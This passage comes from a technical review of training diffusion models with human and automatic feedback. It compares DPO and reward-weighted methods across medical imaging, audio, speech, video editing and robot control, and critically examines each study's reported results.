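Wang and colleagues used this feedback in two ways. First, they trained a reward model on the good and bad labels, then applied reward-weighted training with a real-data term, as in the bone marrow study. Second, they used D3PO, the version of DPO that compares individual denoising steps. Both methods used the same pool of feedback, so the comparison between them is unusually direct.

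They then added the generated images to the 3,100 real ones, trained two classifiers to recognise the 20 conditions and tested them on 3,100 other real photographs. One classifier was ResNet18, a small standard image-recognition network. The other was built on DINOv2, a network already trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. Medical experts also checked 200 generated images per method against the checklists.

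| Training images for the classifier | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 F1 | DINOv2 accuracy | Generated images that met three or more criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.3% | 28.7 | 49.9% | – |
| Real and text-to-image, no feedback | 25.6% | 24.6 | 47.7% | 2.0% |
| Real and altered photographs, no feedback | 31.5% | 31.1 | 50.7% | 18.5% |
| Real and reward-weighted training | 33.5% | 30.4 | 51.2% | 38.9% |
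| Real and DPO | 38.3% | 37.0 | 55.0% | 55.5% |

DPO did better than reward weighting on every measure. It led by 4.8 points in ResNet18 accuracy, about twice the margin of error, and by 16.6 points in the experts' check, where the margin of error is about 10 points.

The evidence for reward weighting is mixed, since medically more accurate images don't necessarily make much better training data. Experts found that twice as many images met at least three criteria with feedback as without it. But ResNet18 was only 2 points more accurate when trained with images from the model with feedback than with altered photographs from the model without it. That difference is close to the margin of error, and F1 was slightly lower with feedback.

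The DINOv2 figure for reward weighting may be a mistake. All four results in that row are identical to those from another experiment, in which DPO used cruder checklists. Reward weighting's gain over real data is also 2.21 points in the text but 1.27 in the table. For the cruder checklists, the text and table agree, so the row probably belongs to that experiment. The correct accuracy for reward weighting would then be 52.1%, still below DPO's.

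Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO has an advantage because it needs no reward model, which may be unreliable with so little feedback. The labels may also contribute to the problem. Under the pairing rules, an image that meets four criteria is labeled bad if the other image meets five, while an image that meets three is labeled good if the other meets three or fewer. This doesn't harm DPO, which uses only the comparison within each pair. A reward model, however, evaluates each image separately. If it was trained on these labels, as the paper's description suggests, some of them contradicted each other.

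DPO also pushes the model away from rejected images, whereas reward weighting only gives them less influence. An experiment could separate the two explanations by weighting each image by the share of criteria it meets, so that an image that meets four of the five always gets 0.8. Without that test, the results show only that DPO made better use of these particular labels, not that it would outperform reward weighting with any kind of rating.

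### Detailed checklists and a few hundred pairs

To test how much the checklists matter, Wang and colleagues repeated the DPO training with a single sentence per condition instead of five items. ResNet18 accuracy fell from 38.3% to 32.8%, so more than half of the gain over real data depended on the extra detail. DINOv2 accuracy fell from 55.0% to 51.2%. The AI judge uses the checklists for every image, so an expert who spends more time on a checklist improves all the feedback based on it.

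Classifier accuracy rose with more feedback until about 512 pairs, then levelled off. Only 39% of all pairs had a winner, so this amounts to roughly 200 clear comparisons. The average number of criteria that the generated images met, according to GPT-4o, rose steadily from 1.4 to 3.0 over the whole run. The second half of the training therefore raised GPT-4o's scores without making the images more useful to the classifier.

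The method also worked with much less real data. With 310 real photographs, DINOv2 accuracy was 26.5%. Adding photographs altered by the model without feedback raised it to 30.1%, while those altered by the DPO-tuned model raised it to 37.4%. Using another 310 photographs without diagnoses brought it to 40.3%. Undiagnosed photographs are useful because the model can alter them to show a chosen disease even when the original disease is unknown.

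In all these tests, synthetic images made up a fifth of each training batch. Classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained only on synthetic images did worse than those trained on real ones.

DPO also performed best on a second dataset, SCIN, which contains photographs that Google users donated. ResNet18 accuracy was 23.1% with real data alone, 26.6% with reward weighting and 29.4% with DPO. But these figures are hard to trust, because the reported average recall for DPO is only 11.5%. The paper describes a nearly balanced test set of 340 images in ten classes, and with balanced classes, accuracy and average recall have to be almost equal.

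### CRAFT trains without any human ratings

*CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the ratings. The two papers share a senior author and a base model, but *CRAFT* covers four kinds of image: skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue and photographs of the retina.

GPT-4o first writes a description of every real training image, with the correct diagnosis supplied so that it doesn't have to guess. It also writes one checklist per disease. The reward then comes from MedSigLIP, a medical network that compares images with texts much as CLIP does. For a generated image with vector $e$ and intended diagnosis $y$, the reward is

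$$r = \frac{1}{4} \Big[ \cos(e, e_{\text{description}}) + \cos(e, e_{\text{checklist}}) + \log p(y \mid e) + \cos(e, e_{\text{real}}) \Big].$$

The first two terms measure how well the image matches the description and the checklist. The third is the log-probability that a simple classifier gives to the intended diagnosis. The last compares the generated image with the real one that the description came from.

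Every term is differentiable, so Chung and colleagues could use DRaFT. They applied it only to the last denoising step because using four steps gave worse results. They also kept the ordinary denoising loss on real images, weighting it 0.2 and the reward 0.8. A run on chest X-rays took about 1.3 hours on one GPU.

For testing, they computed the same four measures with SigLIP, a related general-purpose network, and called their average the Clinical Alignment Score. In the table, "new words" means textual inversion, which teaches the model a new word for each disease and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

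| Images | New words only | DPO | New words and LoRA | Same, with detailed prompts | CRAFT | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.327 | 0.331 | 0.376 | 0.390 | 0.417 | 0.492 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.365 | 0.401 | 0.452 |
| Breast tissue | 0.367 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.406 | 0.417 | 0.511 |
| Retina | 0.456 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.521 |

CRAFT scored highest of the trained models on all four. Detailed prompts alone account for a fifth to a third of its gain over LoRA, and the reward accounts for the rest.

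A high alignment score doesn't guarantee a realistic image. On the checklist measure, CRAFT's skin images scored 0.158, higher than the 0.135 for real photographs of the same diseases. The test classifier identified the intended diagnosis in 84% of CRAFT's retina images and 78% of real ones. Generated images that are easier to diagnose than real ones may be too typical, as in the bone marrow study, where automatic feedback lowered recall.

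### Checks with other judges

Because SigLIP and MedSigLIP are similar, Chung and colleagues repeated the scoring for skin and chest images with an unrelated network, MetaCLIP 2, and CRAFT still came first. They also used Lingshu, a separate medical vision-language model, to check the images against the checklists, and they trained classifiers on real and generated images together.

| Images | Checklist pass rate, LoRA | Checklist pass rate, CRAFT | Classifier accuracy, LoRA | Classifier accuracy, CRAFT | Test images |
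|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 58.0% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 66.4% | 3,100 |
| Chest X-ray | 47.6% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 495 |
| Breast tissue | 69.2% | 81.1% | 79.5% | 83.8% | 1,041 |
| Retina | 91.2% | 99.6% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 196 |

Skin images barely improved as judged by Lingshu, although their alignment score rose from 0.376 to 0.417. In the classifier results, CRAFT's lead on chest X-rays and retinas amounts to only about two test images. Only the 4-point gain on breast tissue is larger than chance would easily explain.

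Averages can hide bad images, so Chung and colleagues also measured the share of generated images that scored below a threshold that a quarter of real images fail to reach. For CRAFT, this share was 49% on skin, 61% on chest X-rays, 52% on breast tissue and 77% on retinas. The best other method had 54%, 69%, 87% and 90%. The threshold is harsh on generated images because one of the four measures compares each real image with itself, so real images always score a perfect 1 on it.

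The reward for resembling a real training image could encourage the model to copy. To test for this, Chung and colleagues measured how far each generated image was from its nearest training image and from its nearest test image, using a network that had no other role in the study. The two distances were almost the same, whereas copied images would be much closer to the training images. They note that this result doesn't formally guarantee privacy.

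Two physicians ranked chest X-rays generated by at least four methods for 100 randomly chosen cases, without knowing which method had produced each image. They ranked CRAFT first in 67% of cases, compared with at most 25% expected by chance.

The physicians usually ranked CRAFT's X-rays best, but they compared only synthetic images and didn't mark any as acceptable or unacceptable, so the ranking doesn't show whether the X-rays were good enough. Chung and colleagues themselves describe three failures. An image meant to show pneumonia had no clear patch of dense lung, an enlarged heart had blurred borders, and a supposed build-up of fluid lacked the curved upper edge that would confirm it.

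### Why DPO helped in MAGIC but not in CRAFT

DPO was clearly the best method in MAGIC, but in CRAFT's comparison it barely beat the model that had only learned new words, and it scored below the LoRA model on all four kinds of image. CRAFT reports following MAGIC's set-up and using the same number of pairs, 1,024 per dataset, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

The most important difference is probably the source of the pairs. MAGIC collected feedback on images from the current model throughout training. In CRAFT's version, all the pairs came from the LoRA model before DPO training began, so the feedback didn't cover any new faults that appeared during training.

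CRAFT's labels were probably noisier as well. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, picked a winner in every pair, even though the two images differed only in their starting noise. In MAGIC, 61% of pairs had no winner under the checklist. If CRAFT's pairs were similar, most of MedGemma's choices were close to arbitrary.

The starting images matter too. Even without feedback, 18.5% of the images MAGIC made by altering real photographs met three or more criteria, compared with only 2% of those its model generated from text alone. In CRAFT's test, the models had to generate images from text, so many DPO pairs may have consisted of two bad images.

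No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. DPO's scores in CRAFT are so close to those of the model with new words only that the DPO training may have had little effect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against DPO in general, and it provides no evidence about reward-weighted training, which Chung and colleagues didn't test.

### Classifiers and measurements as rewards

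A classifier is an even simpler substitute for an expert. *RL4Med-DDPO* (Saremi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used a policy gradient method (DDPO) to make generated close-up images of moles and melanomas match their prompts. A prompt named a diagnosis and an artefact common in these images, such as hair, gel bubbles, ink or a ruler. The reward was the share of these attributes that a classifier correctly identified in the image.

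The share of images with exactly the requested attributes rose from 6% to 17%. However, the test used the same kind of classifier as the reward, and no doctor looked at the images. Adding the generated images to real training data raised the F1 for detecting gel bubbles from 0.66 to 0.70. For hair, rulers and ink, F1 changed by 0.01 at most. The published results cover only artefact detection, so they don't show whether the images help to diagnose melanoma.

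Tyagi, Prathosh and Mausam (2026), in *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation*, warn that training on a classifier's confidence alone can produce unrealistic images that exploit misleading cues. Their method, PRISM, checks several properties in a fixed order. For images of cell nuclei, it first compares the brightness of each cell type with that of real cells, then the texture, and finally the outlines. If $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the rewards for these checks, each between 0 and 1, the total is

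$$r = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\, G_k, \qquad G_1 = 1, \qquad G_k = \max\Big( 0.1,\; \prod_{j<k} r_j \Big) \;\text{ for } k > 1.$$

An image gets little reward for a later check if it failed an earlier one. Suppose an image scores 0.9 for both texture and outlines but has the wrong brightness and scores only 0.2 for it. A plain average would be 0.67, but this formula gives 0.18. If brightness also scored 0.9, the total would be 0.81. The minimum of 0.1 leaves some reward for later checks, so the model can still learn from them.

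Tyagi and colleagues trained other models on the generated images. Compared with the closest competing method, outlining of cell nuclei improved by 2.3%, the error in measuring intestinal tissue for coeliac disease fell by 8.5%, and the F1 score for classifying skin lesions rose by 5.9%. The rewards depend on networks trained on existing labelled data, so PRISM can't correct a mistake that those networks share.

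Other studies get automatic feedback from the task itself. *Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis* (2025) trains a network on real surgical images for a task such as outlining instruments or organs. It then sorts synthetic images into preferred and rejected ones for preference training, based on the network's results on them. *MedicalDPO* (2026) predicts PET scans, which show activity in the body, from CT scans, which show its structure. Its preferences depend on how faithful the predicted scan is in position, intensity and structure.

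*JustLLMGRPO* (2026) trains the language model that writes the image model's prompts and leaves the image model unchanged. For each original prompt, the language model writes five new versions, and the image model draws a chest X-ray from each. The reward measures how much better each X-ray is than one drawn from the original prompt with the same starting noise, which reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. However, better prompts can't help with a finding that the image model can't draw.

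### Likes and dislikes from doctors

Some researchers have kept doctors in the training loop. *PrefPaint* (Bui, Phung and colleagues, 2026) generates images of polyps, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. The user marks a region in a real colon image, and the model fills it with a polyp. Doctors click "like" or "dislike" for each generated image in a web interface, and the model trains on their answers using D3PO. A round of training takes up to 20 minutes on one GPU, which a hospital could afford.

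Twenty-eight people aged 16 to 30 tested PrefPaint by rating images from 1 to 5. Three were doctors, and most of the others were computer science students. They compared PrefPaint with two versions of Stable Diffusion that had no further training, and with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes on example images without feedback. They rated images of sessile polyps, which have a broad base, and pedunculated polyps, which grow on a stalk.

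| Method | Doctors, sessile | Doctors, pedunculated | Others, sessile | Others, pedunculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| DreamBooth | 1.82 | 1.95 | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 1.82 | 2.05 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| PrefPaint | 3.73 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.34 |

The doctors were much stricter than the other participants, especially about the older methods. The students thought the Stable Diffusion 2 images were fairly good, while the doctors thought they were bad. A study without doctors would have missed how poor the older methods' polyp images were and understated the improvement.

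However, each of the doctors' averages seems to come from only 22 ratings, since all of them are whole multiples of 1/22. Bui and colleagues also don't report how many likes and dislikes they used for training, or whether the same doctors gave both the feedback and the test ratings, as HERO's raters did.

### Choosing the image that shows the disease

In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to compare pairs of images, aiming to generate better images of patients who are rare in medical datasets, such as people with dark skin, who make up 10.6% of the study's skin images. Physicians chose the image that better fitted a prompt such as "Age above 75, Demented". For dementia, they looked for wider grooves in the surface of the brain rather than the sharpest scan.

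Li and colleagues trained a reward model $r_\phi$ on these choices and used it in a loss similar to that of DPO. With $E(x)$ for the denoising error on image $x$, and $x^w$ and $x^l$ for the preferred and rejected images, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E} \Big[ \log \sigma \Big( \lambda \big[\, r_\phi(x^w) - r_\phi(x^l) - \beta \big( E(x^w) - E(x^l) \big) \big] \Big) \Big].$$

Only $E$ depends on the diffusion model, so training lowers the error on the preferred image relative to the rejected one. The reward model affects only how strongly training does this, and the effect weakens as the reward model separates the two images more clearly. Unlike the usual DPO loss, this loss does not include a comparison with the base model.

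The full method also shows the model rare groups more often and adds a loss meant to keep different groups distinct. When training classifiers, Li and colleagues gave more weight to groups with low accuracy. For men, on whom the classifier had done worse than on women, its ability to separate diseases on chest X-rays rose from 0.71 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because all these changes were made together, the main results don't show how much the physicians' choices contributed.

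In a separate blinded test, Li and colleagues showed the reviewer 20 pairs of images for each of the three image types. Each pair contained a real and a generated image, and the reviewer chose the one that better showed the features of the disease. The reviewer chose the generated image in 17 of the 20 pairs for skin, 11 for chest X-rays and 5 for brain scans.

Real skin cases are often mild or unusual, so a generated image with exaggerated textbook signs can be chosen over a photograph when the question is about the features of a disease. The result for skin therefore doesn't show that the generated images were more realistic. The brain scans probably did worse because the signs of dementia are subtle in a single slice. With 20 pairs, the results are also imprecise, and the true rate for chest X-rays could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

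### What still needs an expert

An AI judge can apply written criteria to thousands of images. In MAGIC, GPT-4o gave about 10,000 yes-or-no answers during training, while the dermatologists contributed 100 written checklist items. Experts then gave about 5,000 answers to test the results. Most of the expert work on individual images thus moved from training to evaluation.

A photograph can't show every feature on a checklist. MAGIC's item on the texture of actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, includes a hard or wart-like feel. CRAFT's checklist for prurigo nodularis includes "extremely itchy nodules". An AI judge can only guess at such features, so a doctor should remove or rewrite these items before training begins. A doctor also has to notice faults that no checklist item covers.

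The AI judge also needs to be checked, but neither MAGIC nor CRAFT reports how often its judge and a doctor agreed on the same image. At ten seconds per image, a doctor could answer one question about 300 images in 50 minutes. If the doctor and the judge agreed on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The comparison should include images from late in training, when over-optimisation is most likely, and enough examples of each skin tone to reveal differences in agreement between skin tones.

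Detecting rare but serious faults takes a larger sample. If a doctor finds no examples of a fault in 300 randomly chosen images, the fault's true rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 images, again close to the size of the bone marrow study. An AI judge could search a larger set for suspicious images, but a doctor would still have to check a sample of the images it passed.

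None of these studies shows a benefit in clinical use. MAGIC, PrefPaint, CRAFT, RL4Med-DDPO and FairGen all relied on existing image collections, and Li and colleagues state that their tests are not a prospective clinical validation. The classifiers are also far too inaccurate for clinical use. MAGIC's best one identified the correct condition in 55% of photographs, and CRAFT's chest X-ray classifier was right 57% of the time with only four possible answers. A clinical test would need a diagnostic system that is already good enough to use. Researchers would train one version with the synthetic images and one without, then compare the two on new patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

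## Audio, video, image editing and robot control

A rater can judge a still image at a glance, but judging a sound clip or a video takes at least as long as playing it, and judging an edited image requires comparing it with the original. In robot control, the model outputs a series of movements, and people judge their effect on the scene.

### Sound effects and music

*BATON* (Liao, Han et al., 2024) applied the three-step method to sound. Its base model, TANGO, generated ten-second clips from text but often left out a sound or put sounds in the wrong order. Annotators judged whether each of 2,763 generated clips matched its prompt, with the option to skip. They accepted 56% of the clips in a task that tested whether all the requested sounds were present, and 38% in one that tested their order. A reward model built on CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, learned to predict these judgments.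 Fine-tuning used its predictions to weight the denoising loss on 4,800 generated clips and added a loss term for real data. Forty listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. On the order task, the average rating rose from 3.83 to 4.41 for matching the prompt and from 4.15 to 4.68 for sound quality. Fréchet audio distance, the audio counterpart of FID, got slightly worse.

The experiment also included a control model trained on the same clips without reward weights. The bone marrow study may have lacked such a control. On the order task, CLAP similarity between clip and prompt was 35.9% for the base model, 37.5% for the control and 41.9% for the model trained with the weights. Most of the gain therefore came from the ratings, although CLAP similarity favors a reward model built on CLAP.

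Later audio methods mostly use preference pairs or several rewards. According to *VoxAudio* (2026), Tango 2 used DPO, and TangoFlux built its preference pairs by ranking clips by CLAP similarity. *VoxAudio* describes training with DiffusionNFT on a mix of rewards for meaning, language, aesthetics and timing. For music, *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) chooses DPO pairs using rewards for text match, production quality and semantic consistency. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) pools four open datasets of music preferences to train one reward model, so a team doesn't have to collect its own ratings.

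### Speech

In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to fine-tune WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model trained on 24 hours of one woman's speech. Their reward model was UTMOS, an existing model that predicts the average rating from 1 to 5 that listeners would give a recording. They checked the results with NISQA, a separate network that also predicts listener ratings, and with a speech recogniser, whose transcripts show how many words came out wrong.

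| Speech | UTMOS (training reward) | NISQA | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.20 | 4.37 | 1.0% |
| Base model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5% |
| Reward-weighted training | 2.18 | 3.00 | 8.9% |
| DDPO | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1% |
| DPOK | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1% |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2% |

DLPO, which the team first described in *DLPO* (2024), is a policy gradient that subtracts the denoising error from the reward:

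$$\alpha\, r(x_0, c) - \beta\, \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \big\|.$$

The second term keeps the model good at denoising, much as a real-data term would. Training on that term alone raised UTMOS to 3.16, a gain about a third as large as DLPO's, but lowered NISQA to 3.45.

Reward weighting and DDPO made the speech worse, even as measured by the reward they trained on. Chen and colleagues suggest that reward weighting suffered from a fixed dataset, but *DLPO* describes online training for all the methods. The reward's zero point may be part of the problem. Weights are proportional to the raw score, so a clip with a UTMOS of 3.2 gets only 14% more weight than one with 2.8. The formula given for DDPO also uses the raw reward, without subtracting an average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against either method for speech in general.

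Eleven listeners also compared 20 pairs of recordings. They preferred an earlier version of the DLPO model in 67% of comparisons and the base model in 14%.

### Image editing

When a model edits a photograph on instruction, raters must check that it made the requested change and no others. In *HIVE*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank five edits of each of 3,634 images. Annotators could report that a set was impossible to rank, for example because no edit followed the instruction or all five looked alike. Only 1,412 sets (39%) remained usable.

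The reward model takes the original image, the edited image and the instruction as input. Zhang and colleagues used it to rate the 1.45 million image pairs from the editing model's ordinary training, not new samples. They tried two ways of using the ratings. One weights each training example by the exponential of its reward. The other adds a phrase to each training prompt that rates the edit's quality from one to five out of five, and users of the finished model always ask for five. People liked the two versions about equally.

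In a test with 1,000 instructions for real photographs, the version with rewards in the prompt got about 25% more votes than the same model without feedback. It also made fewer unrequested changes. Among the five most common verbs in the instructions, "add" improved the most, but its success rate rose only from 23.5% to 28.7%. Feedback didn't help when all the base model's edits were wrong in the same way.

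### Why video needs three rewards

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare videos separately on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. They separated these because a video can be sharp and match its prompt while almost nothing moves, or move smoothly while showing the wrong thing. Three annotators compared each of the 182,000 pairs of videos, which came from 12 video generators.

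The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on their choices predicted 72.6% of new choices, compared with 70.2% for one trained on their ratings. For motion quality, the figures were 73.5% and 65.6%. This comparison is better controlled than the one for Qwen-Image-2.0, which favoured ratings. However, it measures how well each model predicts choices, not which one produces better videos after fine-tuning.

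The final reward model, VideoReward, also learns from ties:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}, \qquad \theta = 5,$$

where the probability left over after $A \succ B$ and $B \succ A$ belongs to a tie. Two videos with equal rewards tie with probability 2/3. Without this change, the reward model often gave tied videos clearly different rewards.

The three rewards also have to stay separate inside the network. If the network computes all three after processing the prompt, changing the prompt can change the visual quality reward for the same video. Liu and colleagues place the two quality outputs before the prompt, so these outputs depend only on the video.

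In one experiment, the three qualities competed when reward gradients steered the sampling of an already trained model. Steering by visual and motion quality alone beat the unsteered model on the visual reward in 86% of cases and on the motion reward in 93%, but on the prompt-match reward in only 27%. Steering by prompt match alone beat it on the prompt-match reward in 70% of cases, but on the motion reward in only 46%.

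### Reward weighting against DPO for video

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a video model on the average of the three rewards. The last three columns of the table show how often VideoReward scored the fine-tuned model's video higher than the base model's. VBench is a separate automatic benchmark.

| Method | VBench | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
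| Training on preferred videos only | 82.3 | 61% | 76% | 46% |
| Reward-weighted training | 82.3 | 59% | 70% | 48% |
| DPO, direct translation to flow matching | 80.9 | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| DPO, equal weight at all noise levels | 83.4 | 91% | 81% | 68% |

Reward weighting did no better than plain training on the preferred videos. Both methods train the model to imitate videos from other generators, which may be why they helped so little. DPO avoided the same problem when it was used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL.

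The direct translation of Diffusion-DPO multiplies the velocity errors by $(1-t)^2$, which almost removes the restraint on the model at high noise levels. This version improved both kinds of quality but often ignored the prompt. Using the same weight at every noise level fixed that. VideoReward supplied both the training labels and the win rates, so the large percentages probably overstate the improvement. Human raters also preferred the better DPO version to the base model, but that test didn't include reward weighting.

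Tests with people can show much smaller gains. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which uses an unmodified vision-language model as a differentiable reward, reports that people preferred the fine-tuned model in 29% of comparisons and the base model in 17%. The other 54% had no winner.

### Rewards that freeze the picture

Even training with a separate motion reward may not make videos move more. When Choi and colleagues trained the video model Wan2.1 on the three VideoReward scores, VBench's measure of how much videos move fell from 54.2 to 2.8. With HPSv3 in place of the visual quality reward, training raised the overall VBench score from 76.0 to 80.4, but the movement measure still fell to 5.6. The annotation guidelines had told raters to mark down still scenes, but the reward model may have learned mainly to penalise sudden jumps and distorted limbs, which are rare in nearly still videos.

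Choi and colleagues added a reward based on optical flow, which tracks how far each part of the picture moves between frames. The motion measure rose to 75.0 and the overall score to 84.1. VBench also uses optical flow to measure motion, so its motion measure resembles the reward.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) uses human ratings to confirm the problem. In 500 votes, 25 people rejected videos with suppressed or fabricated motion. VideoReward's motion score instead favored completely frozen videos, which averaged −0.13, over genuine ones, which averaged −0.65. A reward designed for motion agreed with the human majority in 87% of trials.

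### Robot control

A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that controls a robot. It generates a short sequence of actions by removing noise, conditioned on what the robot has just observed. It learns a task from human demonstrations, typically 100 to 200, but a user may later want the task done differently. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such policies for three new preferences in simulation. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the user wants it to stay out of one corner of the workspace. In the other, an arm stacks a red block on a green one, and the user wants the blocks either better centred or better aligned.

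For each preference, a person compared 1,024 pairs of scenes, and a Bradley–Terry model learned a reward $\hat r(s)$ for a single scene $s$. A sequence of $n$ actions $A$ then earns the sum of the rewards of the scenes that follow:

$$r(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat r(s_{t+j}).$$

Chen and colleagues trained the policy on this reward with a policy gradient and a KL penalty.

The penalty matters more here than in image generation, because the reward covers only the new preference. A robot that avoided the corner and never touched the block would earn a high reward. Only the penalty keeps the original task in the training objective. In the pushing task, a weak penalty led to a large drop in the success rate, while a strong one left the robot's behaviour almost unchanged. The effect was less clear in the stacking task, where neater placement also helps the tower stand.

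| Preference | Task success before | Task success after | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the corner | 98% | 90% | Average length rose from 58 to 120 steps |
| Centre the blocks | 88% | 92% | Final offset fell from 3.9 to 0.9 cm |
| Align the blocks | 88% | 96% | Final misalignment fell from 33° to 21° |

The published averages are consistent with 50 test runs per task. If there were 50, the number of successful runs changed by only two to four, which could be chance. The blocks' final positions changed much more.

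### What a rating costs in each domain

| Output | What a rater has to do | Check that needs no new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sound clip | Listen for ten seconds | CLAP similarity to the prompt |
| Speech | Listen to a sentence | Word errors |
| Edited image | Compare five edits with the original | Similarity to the original image |
| Video | Watch two clips of 3 to 6 seconds and compare them three ways | Amount of motion |
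| Robot scene | Compare two still scenes | Task success, distances and angles |

Playing all of BATON's rated clips once takes 7.7 hours. Playing the 182,000 video pairs once takes roughly 500 hours, or 1,500 for three annotators, not counting the time they need to decide. At five seconds per pair, the scene comparisons for one robot preference take less than an hour and a half. Edited images are quick to look at, but HIVE's annotators had to examine about two and a half sets for every usable ranking.

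The automatic checks are better at detecting damage than at measuring quality. Word errors showed that reward weighting failed on speech, but DPOK's speech had slightly fewer word errors than DLPO's even though its predicted naturalness was lower. Optical flow can detect a frozen video, but it can't measure how naturally a person walks.

Robot control has the most objective checks, because a simulator can measure whether the blocks are stacked and how far apart their centres are. A developer could use those measurements as the reward for the stacking preferences and skip the human comparisons. Ratings would be more useful for preferences that are hard to write as a formula, such as moving in a way that people nearby find comfortable, which FDPP didn't test.
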